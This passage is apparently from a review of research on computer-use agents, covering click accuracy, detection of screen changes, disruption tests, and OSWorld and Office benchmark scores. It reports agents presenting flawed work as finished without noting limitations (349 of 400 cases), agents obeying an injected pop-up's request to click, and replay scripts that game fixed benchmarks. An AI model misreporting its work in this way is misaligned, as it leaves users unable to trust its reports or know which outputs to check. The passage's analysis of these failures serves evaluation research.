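Another GUI-Actor experiment better supports the idea that models have more information about a target's location than their written coordinates show. The researchers left Qwen2-VL-7B unchanged and trained only the added network, which has about 103 million parameters. The combination hit 73.5 percent of the targets in ScreenSpot and 22.9 percent in ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 55.3 and 1.6 percent for Qwen2-VL-7B alone with written coordinates. Much of the information needed to find the target must already have been in the unchanged model. But the added network was trained on about a million screenshots, so it may have learned something about interfaces itself.

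Errors in writing the digits don't seem to be the cause. The researchers took several answers to the same question from each model that writes coordinates, and the answers were almost identical, whether right or wrong, for example (0.898, 0.667) and (0.899, 0.666). If a model had located the target correctly but sometimes written a wrong digit, its answers would have been much more scattered.

*V2P* (2026) reports that attention often leaks into the background or spreads too evenly over the target. Using attention instead of written coordinates also can't correct a click if the attention is already on the wrong element. GUI-Actor was one of the ten models in the ConClick study, and like the others it most often missed by clicking an element far from the target. On items that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, Zhang and colleagues found that the model's attention didn't consistently favour the target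 over the distractor.

### When the help does more than intended

The largest improvement from marks in a recent model comes from GUI-Primitives, the test of spatial relations. Jahin and Parvez marked only two elements on each screenshot, the correct one and the other candidate of the pair, and asked the model to name a mark. The results were as follows:

| Model | Without marks | With two marks |
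|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

A model that picked one of the two marks at random would score 50 percent, so guessing could explain nearly all of OS-Atlas's 42-point gain and most of Qwen's. On questions about position in a list, Qwen scored 81 percent without marks and about 49 percent with them, so the marks seem to have made it guess on questions it could already answer.

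If GPT-5 picked at random whenever it couldn't identify the right element, its score of 87 percent means it identified the right one about 74 percent of the time, since $0.74 + 0.26/2 = 0.87$. Together with its poor results with zooming, this suggests that GPT-5 often interpreted the instruction correctly but couldn't find the element or couldn't give its position. The experiment can't separate these two problems, because the marks narrowed the search to two elements and also removed the need for coordinates. Jahin and Parvez therefore treat the result as an upper bound. A real agent has no one to mark the right answer and a single alternative, and software that marks every element would bring back the crowding that caused problems for GPT-4V.

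A small gain is just as hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below chance, so it probably had trouble with the marks or the answer format. Its result is not evidence that it could already find the candidates without help.

Gains from different kinds of help also do not measure separate causes of error. On the reworded OSWorld-G instructions, the one-step version of ReLaViS scored 59.3 percent. Searching in four steps raised the score by 3.2 points, and zooming raised it by 9.0. Using both raised it by only 8.9 points, compared with about 12 if the two methods had corrected different errors. Zooming could apparently correct the same errors as the stepwise search, so these gains do not show that poor search caused 3 points of error and lost resolution another 9.

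## Tests of whether models notice what has changed on screen

An agent can find a button from one screenshot, but it has to compare two to know whether its click worked. Suppose the spreadsheet agent has just pressed Ctrl+S. If the file saved, perhaps only one character in the title bar will change. If Calc has opened a dialog box about the file format, anything the agent types next will go to that box. If a calendar reminder has appeared in the corner, that change has nothing to do with the save. An agent that confuses these cases may save twice, type into the wrong window or take the reminder as a sign that the save worked.

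A screenshot shows only part of the computer's state, so two different states can look almost the same, as Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) point out in *Desktop-Delta Bench*. Sometimes the only sure way to tell them apart is to reopen the file.

### How Desktop-Delta Bench works

The benchmark tests whether a model understands changes on the screen, without requiring it to operate anything. People carried out 50 office tasks on a Linux desktop, using about 15 programs, while software captured the screen ten times a second and logged every click and keystroke.

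In one kind of question, the model sees the screen just before and just after a single action, without the task instruction, and must identify the action. It chooses between a click, a drag, a scroll, typed text and a key command, and gives details such as where the click landed or which keys the person pressed. The test has 1,550 of these before-and-after pairs, and the action is a click in 71 percent of them.

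In the other kind of question, the model sees three screenshots, labelled A, B and C in shuffled order, and has to put them in chronological order. The screenshots are seconds or minutes apart, with many actions in between. In 105 of the 463 items, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording, which represents the stale window or wrong file that can mislead a working agent. The model has to leave out any decoy without being told whether there is one. There are 12 possible answers, so a random guess is right 8.3 percent of the time. Each model answered every ordering question four times, with and without the task instruction at each of two reasoning settings.

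Pillai and colleagues chose the tasks to cover three kinds of failure:

| Failure dimension | What the model has to follow | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| State verification | Hidden, saved or very precise changes | Save a document, reopen it and check the edits |
| Source and item tracking | The right file, version or row | Attach the current signed contract to an email |
| Context-aware control | Interruptions, corrections and reasons to stop | Continue writing after a notice takes the focus |

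A second person reviewed each of the 3,209 candidate items and kept 2,013. The review removed pairs in which the second screenshot didn't clearly show the action's effect, for instance because the program was slow or a save had failed. This makes the answers fair, but it also removes the cases a working agent most needs to recognise, so the benchmark does little to test whether models notice when nothing has changed.

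### One ordering item, step by step

Suppose the task is to save a document and check the edits. Screenshot A shows the finished file in its folder with the word processor closed, B shows an empty document, and C shows the document with a new paragraph. The correct order is B, C, A, and no screenshot should be marked as unrelated.

The main score, exact match, gives credit only when the complete order is correct. A second score counts how many pairs are in the right order. If the correct answer is B, C, A, a model that copies the order of the labels and answers A, B, C gets one pair out of three right and no credit for an exact match.

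If a similar document from another recording replaces A, the correct answer becomes B, C, with A marked as unrelated. A model that answers C, B and marks A as unrelated has identified the decoy but still fails the item because the order is wrong.

### What the models scored

These are the results with the task instruction and the higher of two reasoning settings. The last column is for the single-action questions:

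| Model | Order correct, no decoy | Decoy spotted | Decoy spotted and order correct | Action type (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.0% | 96.2% | 64.8% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.5% | 92.4% | 54.3% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.7% | 97.1% | 51.4% | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 54.3% | 33.3% | 0.75 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.9% | 87.6% | 46.7% | 0.63 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.6% | 27.6% | 15.2% | 0.56 |
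| Holo3.1-35B-A3B | 28.2% | 21.0% | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.9% | 81.0% | 41.9% | 0.48 |

Models are much better at spotting a screenshot that doesn't belong than at putting the others in order. When Claude Opus 4.8 correctly excluded the one that didn't belong, it ordered the other two correctly only 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so 67 percent of the time.

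The task instruction helped models spot decoys but not track the order of changes. Averaged over all the models and settings, it raised the share of decoys spotted by 6.9 points and lowered exact matches on items without decoys by 2.2 points. An instruction to edit a particular report shows which windows belong to the task, but not which edit came first. When given only images, all eight models did worst on recordings with a correction or update partway through.

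Some of the weaker models seem to default to the order in which they receive the images. Between 38 and 46 percent of the wrong answers from GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 were A, B, C, while at most 5.5 percent were C, B, A.

For the single-action questions, the score for each type of action is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For drags, $P$ is the share of the model's "drag" answers that were correct, and $R$ is the share of real drags that it recognised. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five types, so a model that always answers "click" gets only 0.17. Gemini's best result was 0.80, the average of 0.96 for clicks, 0.93 for typed text, 0.75 for drags, 0.70 for scrolls and 0.66 for key commands. It named the exact keys in 46.4 percent of the key commands, more than any other model. Key commands are probably hard to recognise because many, like Ctrl+S, barely change the screen.

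A working agent has an easier job because it knows which action it has just taken and receives its screenshots in order. Pillai and colleagues also give no score for people. Some of the ordering items may be hard for anyone, so a score of 65 percent shows that the models make many mistakes but not how far they fall short of a person.

### Disruptions during a live task

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tested what happens when something unexpected appears while an agent is working. They ran OSWorld's 369 tasks undisturbed and then with each of nine disruptions. The first row of the table gives success without disruption, and the others give the fall in percentage points:

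| Disruption | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (success rate) | 24.2% | 22.4% | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Pop-up a quarter of the screen in size | 13.9 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| Locked screen at the start | 13.7 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Screenshot at half the resolution | 12.5 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Another program open | 5.0 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| All windows minimised at step 3 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
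| No internet connection | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Stray click on a button at step 3 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Line of subtitles at the bottom | 1.5 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Fifty small red stars | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The subtitles and stars did little harm to the agents. A second open program did more, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about two-thirds of its successes when one was present. It lost as many when the windows were minimised. Sun and colleagues didn't test people, but most people would barely notice the subtitles or the second program, and would find the stars annoying but easy to ignore. They would certainly notice minimised windows, but could restore them with a click.

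The largest drops are harder to interpret. The pop-up included a request to click, so the test measures whether models follow such requests as well as whether they get distracted. The software also drew the pop-up on the screenshot instead of opening a real window, so clicking on it couldn't close it. UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked on the pop-up even when the button it needed was visible.

The locked screen mainly tests whether the agent has the password. The prompt for the general models included it, but the prompt for UI-TARS didn't, and a person without it would have been stuck too. Some of the tasks need the internet, so nobody could have finished them offline. In the halved-resolution test, the published procedure shrinks the screenshot but has no step for scaling the model's coordinates back up, so part of the drop in performance may come from the harness.

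The recorded runs give clearer evidence about noticing changes. In one, a stray click opened a menu while UI-TARS-1.5-7B was creating a file, and the agent went on to use the menu to save the file, which didn't exist yet. In another, it attributed a window's disappearance to its own previous action. Without an internet connection, it kept trying actions that couldn't work. Sun and colleagues then trained the model on disrupted tasks and also used the trained model as a helper that describes each change on the screen and checks the starting state for faults. Success rose from 10.3 to 21.5 percent with pop-ups and from 10.5 to 20.2 percent with the locked screen. With the locked screen, however, the helper reported the problem and the agent then worked on a repaired machine.

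All of these agents are now old. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, a November 2026 study by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra averaged 88 percent on 55 selected OSWorld tasks. The falls in the table can't be extrapolated to a model at that level. *RealGUINoise* (2026) reports a similar pattern to the table's in seven agents tested with 42 kinds of interface noise. The noise lowered their success and changed the actions they took even in tasks they completed.

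### Why models miss changes

One proposed explanation for missed changes is that a small change gets lost in a large image, and another is that the model sees what it expects to see. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*. The agent they used has a step, called the reflector, that compares the screenshots before and after each action and judges whether the action worked. With the specialised model GUI-Owl-32B, the agent failed 223 OSWorld tasks. They traced 61 of those failures to a wrong judgement by the reflector, which had misread what changed in 43 cases and drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct reading in the other 18.

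They then changed the reflector in two ways. Software compared the two screenshots pixel by pixel and drew numbered boxes around the differences, and the model had to describe the changes before judging the action. While describing them, the model knew where the agent had clicked but not what the click was meant to achieve. The researchers also tested versions without some of these parts:

| Reflector | OSWorld tasks completed |
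|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.9% |
| Changes boxed, no separate description | 38.1% |
| Separate description, no boxes | 42.1% |
| Both | 44.8% |
| Both, but told the purpose of the action | 43.5% |

Drawing boxes around the changes barely helped by itself, so their small size can't be the whole problem. Most of the gain came from making the model state what had changed before it decided whether the action had worked. Once the model was describing changes, the boxes added 2.7 points, which suggests that it still overlooked some without them. Hiding the purpose of the action added only 1.4 points, or about five tasks out of 361. Expectations may well mislead the model, but this evidence suggests the effect is small.

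Changing the image size is another way to test the first explanation. In *EvoGUI*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked models similar questions about recordings of people using websites. When they doubled the screenshots' maximum side from 512 to 1,024 pixels, all eight Qwen models they compared improved by 3 to 8 points at naming the action between two screens. The larger images didn't reliably help the models choose which of two screens came next when the wrong option was a later screen from the same recording. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 28 models, got 67.9 percent of those questions right, and the other 27 scored between 39 and 63 percent, around the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the wrong option came from another recording, Gemini 3 Flash got 99.7 percent right. More detail evidently helps a model see that something changed, but not understand how far one action can take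 a task.

A third explanation is that an agent loses track among many similar screenshots. *HiconAgent* (2025) gives a single example, in which a model chose the right element with one earlier step in view and the wrong one with two. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of screenshots given to eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Going from five screenshots to ten changed average scores by between −0.9 and +1.9 points. For Qwen3.8 Flash Next, success rose from 76.9 percent with one screenshot to 84.9 with three, and was about 82.5 with four, five and ten. This suggests that the model may benefit from having an earlier screen to compare. Smaller models may not be able to use an earlier screen, since *CUA-Lite* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B did about as well with only the latest screenshot as with the latest four.

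Long histories can also help. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an agent that keeps up to 20 screenshots to track its progress. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the full text of earlier steps with brief summaries and kept one screenshot, all eight models did worse, by 7 to 24 points. These experiments are evidence against history length as a major cause, but they don't test the effect of similarity because none of them varied how alike the screenshots were. The *EvoGUI* results suggest that similar screens from one task are hard to tell apart even when there are only a few.

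Sometimes the model cannot notice a change because it happens between screenshots. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average gap of 6.5 seconds on OSWorld between taking a screenshot and carrying out the action based on it. They added a small model that monitors the screen continuously, interrupts the main model when a dialog opens, and cancels a click if its target has disappeared. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, this raised success from 39.5 to 44.2 percent, a gain of about two tasks. On 100 ordinary OSWorld tasks, success was about the same with the added model (68.0 percent) as without it (66.3 percent), but the agent wasted about half as much time.

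## Short tasks on live desktops

Live benchmarks test the whole loop of computer use on a real desktop, while tests with single clicks or pairs of screenshots cover one part at a time. The best-known live benchmark is OSWorld, which supplied the tasks for several of the experiments on disruptions and missed changes. Its top score rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 90 percent in 2026, but the test, the agents' tools and the rules all changed during that period.

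### How OSWorld sets and checks a task

OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Of these, 268 use a single program, such as Chrome, the image editor GIMP or a LibreOffice program, and 101 use several. Eight tasks need Google Drive, which is troublesome to set up, so Xie and colleagues let evaluators skip them and run the other 361.

Each task starts from a snapshot of a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state can be saved and restored. A setup script downloads files, opens programs and arranges windows, so the agent often begins with work already in progress. When the agent stops, another script collects the relevant files or settings and compares them with what the task requires. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions, and preparing the benchmark took nine computer science students about 1,800 hours.

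One task asks the agent to delete Amazon's cookies from Chrome (cookies are small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor). The agent has to find the right page in the settings, pick out Amazon's entries and delete them. The script then checks Chrome's cookie data for any Amazon cookies that are left. The agent can take any route and make any number of wrong turns.

This kind of check is fairer than comparing the agent's clicks with a recorded demonstration, because most tasks have more than one solution. But it can miss damage such as an agent deleting every cookie in the browser, which would log the user out of other websites but still pass a check that looks only at Amazon's cookies. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they found no efficient way to detect such side effects.

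Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because they ask for a feature the program doesn't have. The agent gets credit for one of these if it declares that it can't be done.

### The first results

Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt every task. The students had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before. They completed 72.36 percent of the tasks, compared with 12.24 percent for the best model, and took a median of 112 seconds per task.

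That model, GPT-4, never saw the screen. It read the accessibility tree, which gave it each element's position. The best score from screenshots alone was 5.80 percent, by Gemini Pro Vision. These are the results for four other models with each kind of input:

| Input | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree only | 12.24% (GPT-4) | 11.36% | 4.81% | Not tested |
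| Screenshot only | 5.26% | 5.03% | 5.40% | 2.42% |
| Screenshot and tree | 12.17% | 11.21% | 5.10% | 4.41% |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes | 11.77% | 4.59% | 7.79% | 6.72% |

A program that declared every task impossible would be correct on 30 of the 369 tasks and score 8.1 percent, higher than any model scored from screenshots alone.

Adding the tree more than doubled the scores of GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which suggests that finding things on the screen was a major obstacle for them. It did not help Gemini 1.5 Pro. Numbered boxes helped three of the models but not GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues suspect that boxes add too much clutter on desktops, where a spreadsheet alone may have hundreds of cells, and that some tasks need a more precise position than a box can give. The first explanation fits the later finding that GPT-4V confused numbered boxes more often on crowded screens.

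The researchers also examined 550 failed runs by GPT-4V agents and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75 percent of them. Often the agent had a sound plan but missed its target, adjusted its aim and missed again until it ran out of steps. Stray clicks also opened windows that the agent couldn't get out of.

This is strong evidence that bad clicks were common, but weaker evidence that they caused most of the failures, because a run can contain a bad click and fail for another reason. Agents that received the position of every element as text still failed almost nine tasks in ten, so poor aim can't have been the only serious problem. Many agents lacked knowledge of the software. Asked to reduce an image's brightness in GIMP, one tried menus at random until it reached the limit of 15 steps. Claude 3 Opus treated double-clicking a file as a way to select it.

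The gap between people and models was much the same on Windows. *WINDOWS AGENTARENA* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 154 Windows tasks. People completed 74.5 percent of them, and the best agent, which had numbered boxes and the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot, completed 19.5 percent. The result shows that the difficulty wasn't peculiar to Linux, but it is hardly an independent confirmation, because about two thirds of the tasks were adapted from OSWorld.

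### The rise to 86 percent

By 2025, OSWorld needed repairs because websites had changed their layouts or begun to block automated visitors, and some checks rejected correct work. For example, the designers had marked the task of setting a background in the code editor VS Code as impossible, but some agents did it by installing an extension. In July 2025, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified after working through about 300 reports of such problems. The lab mostly changed the checks, leaving the tasks alone where it could, and began to run agents on a common platform.

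Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, separates models that work through the interface alone from systems with additional help. The help may be the accessibility tree, a separate channel for running code, or several attempts at each task. This table gives the best score of each kind at five dates:

| Date | General model, interface alone | System with added tools or attempts |
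|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | CoACT-1, 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5, 69.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, 72.6% |
| May 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus, 73.3% | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7, 83.6% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% |

The added help raises scores substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 percent by itself and 81.5 percent inside Pointer Agent, which can run code. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6 percent with one attempt per task and scored 69.9 percent when it could choose among ten attempts. A company that quotes a score achieved with such help is not reporting what the underlying model can do by itself with a mouse and keyboard.

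Small specialised models have also improved. H Company's Holo3-35B-A3B averaged 80.4 percent in April 2026, ahead of every general model on the list at the time.

The official list omits several leading models. CodingFleet's *claude fable 5 complete review* repeats scores from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5, which gave 78.7 percent for GPT-5.5, 76.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85.0 for Fable 5. The August list also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI instead reported Astra's score on *OSWorld2.0*, a successor whose workflows take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The nearest figure for Astra on the older tasks is 88 percent, which Zhao and colleagues measured on only 55 selected tasks.

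### How much of the rise is real

The 2024 and 2026 scores are not directly comparable. The 2024 agents had at most 15 steps, while the leading 2026 models had 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9 percent with 15 steps, 58.1 with 50 and 62.9 with 100, so the old limit would have lowered its score by 20 points. Repairing faulty checks must also have raised scores somewhat.

Neither change can account for most of the rise, because older models gained little from them. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored only 5.0 percent on the repaired version with 100 steps, about the same as the screenshot agents of 2024. (It scored 11.0 percent in the undisturbed runs of AgentHijack, which is a reminder of how much a different harness can matter.)

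The newer models may not really be using the interface. In its 2025 review, Epoch AI judged that about 15 percent of the tasks need only a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. In a further 30 percent, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short scripts. For example, it can use a few lines of Python to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which would take a lot of clicking by hand.

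Models on the "interface alone" list have no separate channel for code, but they can open a terminal on the screen and type in it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this to install a package for editing spreadsheets, but didn't count how often this happens.

Even so, scripts can't explain a score of 86 percent. Suppose Claude Fable 5 completed all of the 45 percent of tasks in which code can do much of the work. It would still need

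$$\frac{86 - 45}{100 - 45} \approx 75\%$$

of the rest, in which code is of little use. If it also got credit for every impossible task, and all of those were among the rest, the figure would still be about 70 percent. This is a rough lower bound, since the classification is partly a matter of judgement, but it is far above anything that a model achieved from screenshots in 2024.

The fixed starting states are harder to rule out as a cause. D'Oro and colleagues built a script that replays recorded clicks without checking the screen. It scored 71.1 percent on OSWorld, compared with 70.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, whose runs it copied. Even a weak model could supply the recordings. If a model completed each task 10 percent of the time, 20 attempts per task would produce enough successful runs for a script to score about 88 percent ($1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$). This assumes that the computer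 behaves identically every time, which is only approximately true of OSWorld.

On DigiWorld, the researchers' own benchmark of 15 imitation phone apps, the script fell to 6.9 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7 percent. The screens vary there, so the model must have been reading them. It scored lower than on OSWorld, but the tasks and the device also differ, so the gap doesn't measure memorisation.

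D'Oro and colleagues also compared pairs of DigiWorld set-ups that differed in only one respect. Changing just the visual theme moved Claude's success rate by an average of 16 points, up or down. Some of that difference would appear between repeated runs on identical screens, so the effect of the theme itself is probably smaller. A test like OSWorld, with one fixed set-up per task, can't detect this sensitivity.

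The evidence suggests that the improvement is large and real. Models' clicking became much more accurate on new tests as well as old ones, and the newer agents complete many tasks for which a script is little help. It is unknown how many of the 86 points come from practice on OSWorld's tasks or very similar ones.

### Small leads and repeated attempts

In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4 percent. Each score comes from one run, so the standard deviation of 0.0 that the leaderboard lists for both doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

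Ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which gives an idea of how much scores vary between runs. If Fable 5 and Opus 5 varied by as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about $1.5\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$ points, and two equally good models would differ by at least 2.6 points about a fifth of the time. Fable 5's 2.6-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model, but a 40-point rise is far too large to be chance.

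Repeating each task a few times helps, but the usual formula for the uncertainty breaks down with so few attempts. If an agent completes a task on three attempts out of three, that formula gives a success rate of exactly 100 percent with no uncertainty. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. For a success rate $\hat p$ over $R$ attempts, with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, it is

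$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2R} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{R} + \dfrac{z^2}{4R^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{R}}.$$

Three successes out of three then give a range of 44 to 100 percent, which much better reflects what we can learn from three attempts.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't show how an agent would do on new ones. Tasks in one program share menus and shortcuts, so an agent that can't use GIMP's may fail a whole group of GIMP tasks. In the researchers' simulations, intervals meant to contain the true score 95 percent of the time did so only 17 percent of the time when they allowed only for differences between attempts. Allowing for different set-ups raised this to 56 percent, and also allowing for different tasks raised it to 95 percent.

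Some evaluators use pass@k, which counts a task as completed if any one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The measure comes from programming tests, where it makes sense because a developer can try ten versions of a program and keep only the one that works. D'Oro and colleagues object that an attempt on a computer changes things as it runs. If an agent sends an email to two wrong addresses before it finds the right one, the third attempt doesn't undo the first two. The success rate on a single attempt is therefore the relevant figure for someone who wants to hand over a task.

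### Why passing the human average proves less than it seems to

The human score of 72.36 percent has been a reference point since 2024. Agent S3 passed it in December 2025 with ten attempts per task. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1 percent and became the first general model to pass it through the interface alone. Claude Fable 5 now scores almost 14 points above the human score.

But the students who got that score were beginners with this software. Someone who edits photographs in GIMP every day knows where the brightness control is, while many of the students presumably had to look for it. The students completed only 49.57 percent of the tasks that took people more than three minutes. Xie and colleagues didn't test experienced users, so nobody knows how far above 72 percent they would score.

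The students also took the original OSWorld, which had faulty checks, whereas the newer models took the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. No one has published a human score on OSWorld-Verified, but it would probably be higher than the students' score on the original.

Some human failures probably came from misunderstanding the instructions. One task asks the user to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was clear enough to be fair. They found that the better a reviewer knew the usual standards for slides, images or code, the less ambiguous the instructions seemed. An experienced office worker would therefore know the program better than the students and be better at guessing what the instructions mean.

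Faults in the test also make scores near the top hard to interpret. An agent that scores 86 percent may have been marked wrong on some tasks it did correctly and marked right on others that a careful user would have to redo. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10 percent of the tasks, even after the repairs. Some checks are too strict, such as one that fails a request for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th" unless the agent also sets both times to noon. Others are too lax. One task asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit" in a spreadsheet magnified to 260 percent, but the check accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10 percent. About another tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, so their difficulty can change from month to month.

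Most OSWorld tasks are short. According to an analysis that Epoch AI cites, the median task needs six actions, such as clicking or typing, and only 5 percent need more than 50. A skilled user does many such tasks in a row, remembers what the earlier ones were for and notices when one has gone wrong. But OSWorld restores the computer after every task, so mistakes don't carry over.

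## Office tasks done from screenshots alone

An agent working on OSWorld can open a terminal and write a script, so a completed task there may involve little clicking. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis published findings from a test that ruled out scripts. Agents edited files in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, and the three best models scored 98 percent. The company had built the test as a benchmark but published its findings instead because the test didn't separate the leading models. It called such work "solved".

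### How the test works

In each of the 52 main tasks, the model receives a short brief and some Office files in a real OneDrive folder. It has 15 browser tools for looking, clicking, typing, scrolling and moving between pages and tabs, plus one tool that runs several actions in one call and another that ends the task. Most tasks allow 120 turns, plus 50 more if the model has to deliver a second file, and each has a two-hour limit. A fixed program that uses no AI model then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

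Office tasks done from screenshots alone are an unusually clean test of clicking and typing because the model has few ways around them. It gets no text from inside the document, no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. The page's source code wouldn't help much either, because Office for the web draws much of its interface as an image, so spreadsheet cells don't appear in the code as text. A model that enters the right total in the right cell must have read the figures on the screen, found the cell and typed the number.

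Grading the saved file also covers steps that single-click tests leave out. The agent has to save its work, and in the company's example the grader checks that the other cells haven't changed. OSWorld's checks often miss such unwanted changes. The programs are also more typical of office work. Epoch AI points out that Microsoft Office is much more widely used than OSWorld's free programs.

Graders of this kind can be wrong. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five other benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3 percent of the verdicts were mistaken. Wrongly failed runs can't be a large problem on this test, because models score close to 100 percent and few runs are marked as failures, but its checks could still be too lenient.

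None of the 15 browser tools supports dragging, so the test does not measure whether a model can move a shape or widen a column that way.

### Hardly any points lost to clicking

These are the results for the top four models:

| Model | All 52 tasks | Without the two line tasks | Share of losses on the two line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% | All |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 99.9% | More than 90% |
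| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 99.6% | More than 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 99.5% | More than 80% |

Five models lost no points at all to errors in clicking, typing or saving: Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

This seems to conflict with PointerBench, where no leading model hit more than half of the carets around words. The two tests used different models, but it probably matters more that PointerBench allows only one click, with no chance to check and correct it. In Word, an agent that puts the cursor one letter too far to the left can notice this in the next screenshot and press an arrow key. It can also use shortcuts that don't require a precise click. The models may have misclicked fairly often in the office tasks and corrected the errors before saving.

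The two line tasks, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, require the model to follow a drawn line. Opus lost about 2 percent of the points available on 52 tasks, which is roughly the value of one task, and it lost all of them on these two. Its average score on the pair must therefore have been about

$$1 - \frac{52 \times 0.02}{2} = 0.48.$$

Because 98 percent is rounded, the true value could be from about 35 to 61 percent. Either way, the best models did far worse on these tasks than on the rest. Opus's browser actions did not lower its score, so it presumably traced the line to the wrong place and then successfully entered the wrong answer.

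The headline figure is an average that gives partial credit for each check passed. Strict completion, the share of tasks in which every check passes, can be much lower. For example, if a flawed file typically loses 5 percent because one item in 20 is wrong, Terra's average loss of 0.4 percent on the 50 other tasks would mean that 8 percent of its files contained a mistake. The share of files with a mistake is more useful to someone who has to send the file to a client.

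### Values misread on the screen

Artificial Analysis examined why seven models lost points and found that misreading the screen accounted for between 48 and 100 percent of each model's losses. In the company's example, the agent has to add June purchases of 130, 52 and 18. If it read the 52 as 32, it would type 180 instead of 200 into the correct cell and save the file properly.

A misread value is harder for an agent to catch than a misplaced click, because a wrong click usually leads to a screen that differs from the planned result. After the agent enters a misread number, the next screenshot shows the document exactly as planned, so the agent can find the error only by rereading the original figures correctly.

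Inspecting an image repeatedly doesn't always improve a model's answers, at least with difficult images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 questions about scientific images and lets them run code and inspect the images closely. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59 percent, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question.

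A second test, Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), has models produce a report, spreadsheet or slide deck from work documents such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57 percent on the harder grading criteria. Both tests also require expert knowledge, so their scores don't measure how often a model misreads a spreadsheet cell. The best models still make many mistakes on both tests, even though neither requires them to operate a program through its interface.

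### Mistakes that agents report as finished work

Under the office prompt, the model should finish once it believes the work is complete. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with the model reporting that the work was done, without mentioning any limitations. Most of these reports are probably sincere, since an agent that doesn't notice it has misread a number has no reason to mention it. But they do little to help a person decide which files to check.

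How much this matters depends on how often the agent makes mistakes in the first place. Let $f$ be the share of attempts that lose points and $q$ the share of those that the agent reports as done, here 349/400, or about 0.87. If the agent also reports every perfect attempt as done, the share of "done" reports that are wrong is

$$\frac{qf}{qf + (1-f)}.$$

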